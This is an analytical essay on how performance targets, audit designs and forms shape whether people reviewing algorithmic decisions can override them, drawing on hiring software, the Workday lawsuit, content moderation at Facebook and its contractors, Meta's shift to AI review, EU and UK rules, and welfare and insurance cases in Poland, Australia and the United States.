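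A recruiter who wants to rescue rejected applicants should do better with a targeted search than a random one. She might look for people with high skills and a poor interview grade, or those ranked just below the cut. The Jobindex results are encouraging on this point, at least for gender balance.

Recruiters have still more options if they can change the weights. If the recruiter lowers the interview's weight from 20% to 10% and raises the weight for skills to 60%, Ana's score becomes 54 + 21 + 3 = 78 and she overtakes Ben. The faulty grade still counts, but for less. However, a recruiter could also adjust the weights until a favourite appears on the list, and might choose worse people, like managers who overrule hiring tests. This is a real danger, since Gaudeul's participants tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. The employer could check for this with a record of each change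 and the names that entered and left the list.

Some systems have no weights that recruiters can adjust. A language model that reads a whole application and returns one number implicitly weights different parts of it, and nobody has chosen those weights. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes to estimate them by giving a model systematically varied profiles and measuring how its scores change, a method economists use to study human recruiters. Even if recruiters can't adjust the weights, an employer could use the estimates to decide whether the model is suitable.

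Of these designs, regularly reviewing a sample of candidates from below the cutoff seems the most useful place to start, because an employer can add it to almost any system and use the results to judge whether the other designs are worth the effort. Score bands are also easy to add, and there is a good case for them wherever scores are close.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may determine how much responsibility a software company has for applicants whom recruiters never consider. Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's hiring software. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability. In November 2025 they asked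 to add claims of sex discrimination. They mainly claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice put a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Workday doesn't employ the people who reject applicants, so the plaintiffs argue that it acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Akin reports that the court let this argument proceed because it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The plaintiffs allege that the software did some of the selecting before or instead of a human.

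In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which let other applicants receive notice and join. People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that she wrote that the applicants had allegedly had "to compete on unequal footing" because of Workday's recommendations. Workday replied that the ruling rested on allegations, not evidence. Law360's news page on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that the company failed to remove claims under California law in June 2026. In July the judge refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

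More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The dispute concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which points recruiters to past applicants. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

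That description could be accurate for every applicant a recruiter read about and rejected. For an applicant far down a sorted list, its accuracy depends on whether anyone looked at their application, which may differ between employers using the same feature. This variation supports Workday's argument that the court would have to examine the question job by job, but it doesn't show that humans made all the decisions.

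Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants get rejection or silence from any employer, so they can't tell from those outcomes whether a person read the application, a low score kept recruiters from seeing it, or neither happened. Records of which applicants the software scored and which applications recruiters opened would be far more informative. The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated, and it will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027.

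## Volume and accuracy targets in content moderation

Many content moderators can't choose how long to spend on a post. They work through a queue of flagged posts while their employer times and counts their decisions and checks a sample for mistakes. A moderator who can see that a flag is wrong may still get a better rating by accepting it.

Two standards apply to each moderation decision. The platform's policy determines whether a post, such as a photograph of a wounded man, may stay up, while the employer's performance measures may determine whether the moderator keeps her job. Ideally, the moderators who apply the policy best would also get the best ratings, but that depends on how the employer checks their work.

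Moderators may also disagree with the policy itself. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, describes a moderator in Arizona, whom he calls Miguel, who left up a post calling for autistic people to be sterilised. Miguel found the post offensive, but Facebook's rules at the time protected characteristics such as race and gender, but not autism. He disagreed with the rule but applied it correctly. For judging a moderator's work, a recommendation is wrong if it misapplies the platform's policy, whatever the moderator thinks of that policy.

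### From flag to appeal

When someone uploads the photograph of the wounded man, a classifier estimates how likely it is to break a rule. Typically, the platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores, and sends the rest to human reviewers. User complaints can also send a post to reviewers.

Platforms have to decide which posts moderators see first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends that large or risky services consider how many people might see a post, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to be illegal. At the Phoenix office of Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, posts arrived in no particular order, so a moderator might see a racist joke just before a video of a murder.

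The moderator sees the photograph and perhaps a caption. To recognise it as news reporting, she may need the thread it appeared in, a translation of the comments, or the account's history, which might show that it belongs to a journalist. Newton lists missing context among the main difficulties of the job, along with moderators' limited knowledge of the culture or politics behind a post.

Under some rules, whether a post is allowed depends on the surrounding text. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to take a recent break-up into account when a user expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules on its own but was acceptable after a sentence about having just left a boyfriend. If the user had mentioned the break-up in an earlier post, a moderator who saw only the latest one would probably remove it by mistake.

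Software can have more context than the moderator. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives an example in which someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step would look harmless to a reviewer, but Meta's AI detected a takeover from the combination. A moderator who overrode that warning because the new profile looked normal would be relying on less evidence than the system had.

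The moderator decides whether to remove the post and, if so, which rule it broke. In Phoenix, choosing the wrong rule counted as an error even if the post deserved removal. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for audit. Another Cognizant employee reviewed those decisions, and Facebook staff checked some of the reviews. The person who uploaded a removed post can usually appeal, and another reviewer or an automated system decides whether to restore it.

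Moderators and auditors may also work from different versions of the rules. Facebook usually changed its official policy every second Wednesday, but it issued extra guidance almost daily on an internal feed that sorted posts by engagement instead of date. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of the feed. During crises such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up.

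### Four ways to measure a moderator

Employers can measure moderators by how many items they review, how fast they work, how often an auditor agrees with them, and how often their decisions are overturned on appeal. Under each measure, some errors count against the moderator more than others.

| Measure | What it counts | Errors that cost the moderator least |
|---|---|---|
| Items per shift | Decisions in a working day | Those that take a long time to notice |
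| Handling time | Average seconds per item | The same, such as missing a threat late in a long video |
| Agreement score | Share of audited decisions that match the auditor's | Those the auditor would make too |
| Appeal reversal rate | Share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses | Those nobody appeals, such as leaving up a harmful post |

An employer that sets a target for average handling time in effect sets a daily quota, even if it has no rule about how many posts each moderator must review. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so a moderator who averages 50 seconds per item completes 576 items.

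As with the radiologist's scans, an average time per post leaves room for hard posts only if there are enough easy ones. EDPS notes that checking whether an image shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, 50 seconds a post may be plenty for a moderator who reviews simple spam but far too little for one who reviews threats in local slang.

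The appeal reversal rate favors leaving posts up, whereas a count of missed violations favors removing them. People whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal, but the target of a threat that stays up may never have reported it, or may not know that they can challenge the decision. A moderator who leaves up every doubtful post will therefore have very few reversals. The measure also disadvantages moderators who review posts about politics or war, where users are more likely to contest decisions.

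### When approving everything scores higher

Agreement scores depend on auditors, who can make mistakes, and those mistakes matter most when they repeat the system's mistakes. The scores still seem to be the best protection against careless work, because they at least concern whether decisions are right.

Suppose a system recommends keeping or removing each of 400 posts, and it is wrong about 20. Auditors who can see the recommendations check all 400 posts. They uphold the system's wrong recommendation on 12 of the 20 and make no other mistakes. One moderator corrects all 20 errors, while another approves every recommendation without looking at the posts.

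The auditors agree with the first moderator on the 380 posts the system got right and on the eight system errors the auditors recognised, which is 388 of 400 posts, or 97%. They agree with the second on the same 380 posts and on the 12 errors they missed, which is 392, or 98%. With a 98% target, the first moderator falls short despite making no mistakes, while the second passes without doing any work.

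Approving everything scores higher than careful review whenever the auditors uphold more than half of the system's errors. If the system makes e errors and the auditors uphold a share u of them, the careful moderator loses ue points and the one who approves everything loses (1 − u)e. In the example, a third moderator could earn a perfect score by correcting only the eight errors that the auditors will recognise. The score therefore measures how well a moderator predicts the auditors, and it can raise the override threshold even for someone who is certain that the recommendation is wrong.

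Miguel had noticed the same weakness. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

Auditors might uphold a wrong recommendation for the same reasons moderators do. They may anchor on the label, lack the same context or be in a hurry. Phoenix moderators could challenge an auditor's decision, which they called "getting the point back", but Cognizant later required them to persuade a more senior colleague first. This extra step gives moderators more reason to avoid the dispute by agreeing with the recommendation.

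### Audits that hide the recommendation

The employer can address this problem by choosing posts for audit at random and hiding both the system's recommendation and the moderator's decision, so that auditors have no label to follow. Auditors will still make mistakes, but the mistakes will no longer be concentrated in the cases where the system was wrong.

Suppose the auditors in the example again make 12 mistakes in 400 posts, but at random, so they misjudge 3% of the posts in each group. They still agree with the careful moderator 97% of the time. They agree with the moderator who approves every recommendation on 97% of the 380 correct recommendations and 3% of the 20 wrong ones, which is about 369 posts, or 92.3%.

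| | Really correct | Score when auditors see the label | Score when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects all 20 errors | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Approves everything | 95% | 98% | 92.3% |

The auditors are no more accurate than before, but the better moderator now leads by almost five points. She still misses the 98% target, because auditors who are wrong 3% of the time would give even a perfect moderator a score of 97%. Before setting a target, an employer should measure how often two careful auditors agree with each other, and set the target no higher than that rate.

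Hiding the classifier's label from an auditor does not help if the classifier, the moderator and the auditor all lack the same fact. An auditor who sees a wounded man without the surrounding news report may independently decide that the post is gratuitous violence, just as the classifier did. The auditor needs the thread and the account's history even if the moderator didn't have them, although it would then be unfair to blame the moderator for the error.

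Auditors also have to choose posts without regard to whether the moderator followed the recommendation. If they check every override but only a few decisions that follow it, each override is much more likely to bring the moderator a bad mark. An employer may have good reasons to check overrides closely, such as finding out where the system fails, but those checks should not count toward the moderator's score.

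Small audit samples also make weekly accuracy scores unreliable. Suppose auditors check 55 of a moderator's decisions a week and would agree with 97% of everything she does. By chance alone, she will fall below a 95% target in nearly one week out of four. In the worked example, the difference between 97% and 98% is about half a post in a sample that size, so neither she nor her manager could detect it in a single week. She would notice it gradually, as auditors marked some of her correct overrides as errors and never objected to her approvals.

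### Why platforms set speed targets

Some pressure to work quickly is reasonable, because a harmful post spreads while it waits for review. A threatening video that gets 600 views an hour will get 14,400 views during a day in the queue. A moderator who took as long as she liked over each post could allow more harm than one who worked fast and made a few mistakes.

However, handling time is a small part of a post's wait. Ten moderators who receive 4,000 flagged posts a day would just keep up at 72 seconds per post. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, each person can review only 320 posts a day, and the backlog grows by 800 a day. The 18 extra seconds of review add about three views to the threatening video, while the backlog eventually adds thousands. The platform can avoid those thousands of views by hiring three more moderators to prevent the backlog, or by putting the video near the front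 of the queue.

It would therefore make more sense to set a target for the time between a report and a decision, and to make the managers who control staffing and priorities responsible for it. A moderator controls only her own handling time, and if she is behind, the easiest way to reduce it is to look less carefully. Employers still need to notice when someone does very little work, but they can ask about unusually low totals without holding everyone to the same average.

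### Targets at Facebook's contractors

In 2018 Ellen Silver, Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts" and that Facebook encouraged them to take the time they needed. The following year, Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix. They had no formal quota, but one of them, Miguel, reviewed up to 400 posts a day, spending under 30 seconds on each, and managers asked him to explain if his total fell into the 200s. He could call over an expert colleague when he was unsure, but that used up his time.

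Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above everything else, and set a target of 95%. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and had never met the target for long. Moderators who scored below the target could lose their jobs. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, which summarised a later report by Newton, Facebook's target for Cognizant's Tampa site was 98%, and the site regularly missed it. The moderators may have made many mistakes, but because the guidance kept shifting, some of the shortfall probably came from disagreement about what the rules meant.

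Facebook replied that the accounts Newton had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. It invited him to Phoenix, where, with their boss beside them, five volunteers told him they felt safe and supported. One said most of the posts were mild. Their boss's presence weakens this evidence, but Newton's dozen interviewees were not a random sample of the site's roughly 1,000 moderators either.

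*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) describes the targets set for moderators at Sama, a contractor whose staff in Nairobi moderated posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. It draws on performance reviews and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. Moderators had to average about 50 seconds an item, though employees said the target ranged from 36 to 70 seconds depending on staffing and workload. They also had to match a senior analyst's decision at least 84% of the time, and when the two disagreed, the analyst's decision was final.

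The 50-second target applied even to videos that lasted for hours. Facebook's guidelines told moderators to approve a video after the first 15 seconds if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor AI had flagged a particular moment. Fifteen seconds is about 0.2% of a two-hour video. In effect, the absence of a flag became a recommendation to approve, and moderators had almost no chance to override it because they didn't see the rest of the video.

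TIME found long videos from Ethiopia, then in a civil war, in which speakers began inciting ethnic hatred well into the recording. In one two-hour video, a man called anyone married to a member of either of two large ethnic groups a traitor. An Ethiopian group had reported the video, but it stayed up for at least three months. Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule might explain such delays. That is plausible, but he had no record of what any moderator watched, and too few Amharic speakers or a long queue could also have caused the delays.

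Meta said it asked contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they needed, and that the video rule was meant to keep them from wasting time on long videos with no apparent violations. Sama did not answer questions about its targets. Moderators blamed Sama's managers for the pressure, but one moderator, whom Perrigo calls Idris, thought the managers were afraid of disappointing Facebook. A client can therefore tell moderators to take their time even though its contract gives their employer a reason to hurry them.

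The targets also affected moderators' health. Facebook's software let moderators blur violent images or view them in black and white, but one Sama employee didn't use these options because he worried he might miss a detail and be marked down. A former counsellor at Sama told Perrigo that managers repeatedly refused moderators' requests for breaks because of productivity. In Phoenix, moderators had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from what they had seen. Several people at both sites described symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and in 2020 Facebook paid $52 million to settle a lawsuit over the mental health of some American moderators. Sama said that it had improved its mental health support after employees complained in 2019.

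These figures are several years old, and the contractors may have changed their targets since, but the complaints have continued. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) described moderators as poorly paid, with "gruelling targets" and little psychological support, and said that companies such as Meta and TikTok generally hire them through intermediaries. By 2026, news about moderators was more about whether they would keep their jobs.

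### How much work AI has taken over

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would move much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. According to Meta, the tools found twice as much content soliciting adult sexual services in early tests as its review teams had, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The company said it would switch on each system only after that system consistently outperformed the existing methods.

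By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios article cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, gives a target of more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year for certain kinds of content. Hutchinson's headline applies the 90% figure to staff, which is a different measure.

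TikTok is making a similar change. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that both companies were moving some of the work elsewhere as well as turning to AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that TikTok moderators who had lost their jobs were fighting back.

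Meta plans to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled and reports to the police. Experts will also design, train and evaluate the AI. The company wants software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the most harmful work described in Phoenix and Nairobi.

The posts that remain after AI takes over the easy ones will probably be harder on average, and old handling-time targets won't fit them. Suppose a moderator's daily queue used to contain 360 easy posts that took 30 seconds each and 40 difficult ones that took three minutes each. Her average was 45 seconds. Without the easy posts, her average rises to three minutes even though she works as fast as before. An employer who kept the 45-second target would be giving her a quarter of the time she needs.

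Meta employees have already complained that too few people are left. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Citing the same report, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now have more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

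Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more real violations. If human moderators wrongly removed ten posts out of every hundred, a system with 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove about nine. The employees' complaints could also be true, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. The comparison also depends on how long the human moderators had for each post and what they could see. Outperforming moderators who have 50 seconds per post and cannot see the thread does not show that the AI would outperform moderators with more time and context.

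### What Meta's error figures measure

The best regular evidence on Meta's mistakes is its precision figure, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Social Media Today quotes figures of more than 90% and more than 87%, respectively, for the third quarter of 2025, when Meta first published the measure.

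Meta often describes the same results more flatteringly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. Almost all of those items were never at risk of removal, and for 200 billion items, that rate could still mean up to 200 million errors. The 91% figure is much more informative for someone whose post was removed.

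Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates the figure. Reviewers label a sample of posts that Meta has acted on as violations or not. Because reviewers sometimes make mistakes, Meta may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. This is closer to a proper audit than having one auditor check one moderator, especially if the labellers don't see the original reason for removal. But precision covers only posts that a company acted on, so a company could score 100% while missing most violations.

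Meta tracks missed violations by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. This estimate also depends on the labellers. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, but Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and procedures, so the posts themselves may not have changed. If better training can raise estimated prevalence by about half, earlier reviewers had presumably been overlooking many violations, and agreement scores based on their labels would have counted some of those misses as correct.

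Meta also said in March that it was beginning to use AI to help measure prevalence. An AI could label far more posts than people can. But if it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that enforces the rules, it will approve those mistakes, as the auditors who could see the system's label did. The measured error rate will then fall as the two systems come to agree. Having people label a random sample without seeing either system's answer would guard against this.

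### Appeals and the Digital Services Act

Appeals are another source of evidence, and in the European Union they are one of the few stages of moderation where the law requires human involvement. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

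That paragraph applies only to the complaint, so a platform can still leave the first decision entirely to software. It doesn't specify how much of the work the qualified staff must do themselves or set a minimum time for it. It also doesn't require them to see the thread or forbid their employer from scoring them on how often they confirm the original decision. A reviewer who approves AI-written answers to 500 complaints a day has some involvement in each, but she may be no more able to override them than the Cigna doctors were.

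Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and the error rates of their automated systems. The largest platforms must break the error rates down by official EU language, which should help test the claim that AI moderates some languages much worse than others.

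As with appeals against insurers, the people who complain are not a random sample, so the reversal rate can differ from the platform's overall error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, which matches Facebook's precision of 91%. Thirty of the 90 people whose posts were wrongly removed complain, and so do 30 of the other 910. If the platform judges all 60 complaints correctly, it reverses half of them, although only 9% of its removals were wrong. The reversal figures omit the other 60 mistakes because nobody complained about them.

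The bias can be even stronger at an independent body, which reviews only cases where someone complained to the platform, lost and then appealed again. If it overturned half of the decisions it examined, that would be good evidence that the platform's complaint reviewers had missed errors in those cases, which the platform could then study, but it would not mean that half of all removals were wrong.

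A low reversal rate can mean that the platform made few mistakes or that its reviewers are confirming decisions without reading the complaints. An independent body can help determine which explanation is right by also examining a random sample of the complaints that the platform rejected, including those from people who did not pursue them further.

### Ofcom's performance targets

In Britain, Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act include a measure, ICU C4, that deals directly with performance targets for moderating illegal content. It applies to large services and to smaller ones with several kinds of risk. A company that follows the codes' recommended measures counts as meeting the related duties, but it may comply in other ways.

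Under ICU C4 in Ofcom's June 2026 draft of the consolidated code, which was not yet in force, these services should set at least two targets, one for how long they take to act and one for how accurate their decisions are. They should balance speed against accuracy when setting them, and then monitor their results. Ofcom doesn't specify figures for either target. It treats the measure partly as a safeguard for freedom of expression, presumably because a company with only a speed target would have little reason to avoid removing lawful posts.

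These targets apply to the whole moderation operation, so a company doesn't have to set a handling time for each moderator. Under ICU C6, it should provide enough resources to meet its targets, taking into account surges in demand and the languages its British users need. Under ICU C7, it should also provide training. A company that followed all these measures would respond to a growing backlog by adding people or improving its priorities before cutting the time allowed for each post.

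The draft also recommends that human moderators review an appropriate share of the matches that software finds when it compares uploads with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The share should depend on how accurate the software is, and moderators should give priority to matches that are more likely to be false. They then spend more of their time on the cases where an override is most likely to be right, whereas a uniform handling time spreads it evenly across all cases.

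Ofcom lets companies decide how to measure accuracy, so a company could meet its accuracy target using a monthly agreement score from auditors who can see the system's label. That score could be 98% even if moderators approved every recommendation. Ofcom could make the target much harder to meet this way by asking companies to measure accuracy on random samples, with the system's recommendation hidden from the auditors.

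## Authority to disagree and the penalties for doing so

Hiding the software's answer from auditors keeps a moderator from losing marks for correct overrides, but this helps only if her employer lets her override. A reviewer's authority to disagree depends on whether the rules let her decide differently, whether she can put her decision into effect, and whether she will suffer for it afterwards. Putting it into effect may take a button, a form or a supervisor's signature.

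Some overseers have no authority to intervene. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Other reviewers have the authority, but their software makes it much easier to let a decision through than to stop it. According to the EDPS, even reviewers with both authority and suitable software can use them only if they don't fear open or unspoken consequences from their employer.

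### What a form can do to a reviewer

In a hypothetical hospital, software alerts nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse can start blood tests and antibiotics with one click, but to dismiss the alert she has to write a justification and find a doctor to sign it. She gets an alert for a patient whose pulse is fast because he has just walked back from physiotherapy, and she is 97% sure it is false.

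Acting on a false alert subjects the patient to needless tests and drugs, whereas overriding a true one could kill him. Suppose that overriding a false alert gains the patient 2 and overriding a true one loses him 18. With no burden on the nurse, the override threshold is 18/20, so she should be at least 90% sure that an alert is false before she overrides it. In this case she is 97% sure, so she should override it, for an expected gain to the patient of 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 18 = 1.4.

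If the form and the signature are a burden of 2 to her, the threshold becomes (18 + 2)/20, or 100%, and her best choice is to accept every alert. The same burden would have mattered much less in the earlier example of a missed bleed, where it would have raised the threshold from 10% to 30%. When each error does little harm, even a short form can end overrides, although that harm can still add up over thousands of patients.

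Like the form, the fear of a reprimand adds to the nurse's burden when she overrides an alert. If she rates a reprimand at 10 and expects one after every fifth override, whether or not she was right, it also adds 2 per override. A colleague who accepts every alert fills in no forms and hears no complaints.

### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored people partly on a computer-based interview. HIIG, a German internet research institute, describes one interview question that asked about the main obstacle to returning to work and sounded open-ended, but had 22 fixed answers. About 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents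 were more likely to be placed in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help.

Advisers had permission to change a profile, but they kept the computed one in 99.4% of cases, despite widespread dissatisfaction with the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change. These are job centres' views of the whole system, so they don't show how many individual profiles were wrong. An adviser might also have thought a profile accurate but the help attached to it inadequate.

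The EDPS attributes the advisers' inaction to heavy workloads, too little training, a lack of clear guidance on when and how to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a profile suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides, which the national rules allowed, because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Better training would have helped advisers in those offices recognise more wrong profiles, but it would not have made it any safer to change them.

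*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Giving advisers an override button changes only one of these, the technology.

The override rate may also miss some disagreement. If an adviser helped choose among the 22 answers, she could influence the profile before the software calculated it, and nobody would have counted that as an override. This would have been safer for her than openly changing the profile, but it would have hidden the system's mistakes from the people who could fix them.

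### Robodebt

The managers of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, gave staff a reason to let errors through, although they didn't forbid staff to intervene. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income people reported when they claimed benefits, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. A discrepancy doesn't prove that someone owes money, because they may have earned most of the year's income outside the weeks when they claimed.

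Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that investigations found many staff processed notices without a proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. An employee who spent twenty minutes establishing that a notice was wrong would have had nothing to count toward her target for that time, while a colleague who simply approved the notice would have received credit for it.

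The EDPS treats this mainly as a problem of intentions, because the staff had the power and understanding to override but were working towards the wrong goal. That fairly describes what they did, but conscientious people also respond to targets when their jobs depend on them. An agency that replaced its staff and kept the targets could therefore expect much the same result.

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

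The American company naviHealth had targets for agreement with the software itself. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints a 2023 investigation of the company by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT.

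According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set a target for its care coordinators in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to 101 days.

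One coordinator had 27 patients. If the algorithm projected 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance would be less than five days. A nursing home group told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose projected stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for about another 16. Those extra days alone would be more than three times the coordinator's allowance. To stay within it, she would need other patients to leave early, so supporting a longer stay for one patient would give her a reason to hurry the others.

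Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing her targets, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late. The late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, makes it hard to know how much the length-of-stay target contributed to her dismissal. Others described milder pressure. They said managers asked coordinators why patients had stayed longer than projected, and questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining.

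When coordinators did speak up, their objections often had no effect. In 2021, employees complained in internal messages that a physician reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for seriously ill patients, some of whom still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

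UnitedHealth said that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a coordinator missed the target, supervisors would look into why.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour meant to protect patients. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records individually. Only these physicians issue denials on medical grounds, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

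Even if all of that is true, the algorithm could still have influenced which patients lost their coverage. According to the company, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's need for care, but can choose other dates. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. If her employer gives her lower ratings for long stays, she has a reason to refer doubtful cases. She doesn't deny care herself, but the physician sees a case that a colleague has declined to approve.

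Staff who keep to the projected dates also make the projections look accurate. If the algorithm projects 17 days and payment stops on day 17, many patients will leave then, whether or not they have recovered. A manager comparing projected and actual stays would find a close match, and the figures would hardly show that some patients needed longer.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the court must determine whether the company kept that promise.

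A March order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 about the performance reviews, pay and discipline of its post-acute care coordinators and physicians. UnitedHealth had objected that these records were irrelevant and burdensome to produce. These records are the obvious place to look for evidence of what happened to employees who disagreed with the algorithm. The company must also hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but it does not have to hand over the source code.

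The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In August the parties were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence at that stage (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the timetable that Magistrate Judge Elkins set in May, the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and it should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

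The 90% error rate that news reports on the case often attribute to nH Predict comes from the families' complaint, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with appeals at Cigna and on social media, the group that appealed is too small and self-selected to establish the error rate for everyone else.

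Federal inspectors raised similar concerns in June 2026. Becker's *Senators press UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS on AI-driven Medicare Advantage coverage decisions* reports that 19 insurers together denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing care, that nearly all the denials patients appealed were overturned, and that the inspectors noted naviHealth's role. UnitedHealthcare replied that the inspectors took a narrow view and that appeals often bring new information. The figures are from June 2024 and concern requests for admission. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023, so the findings provide little evidence about the length-of-stay target.

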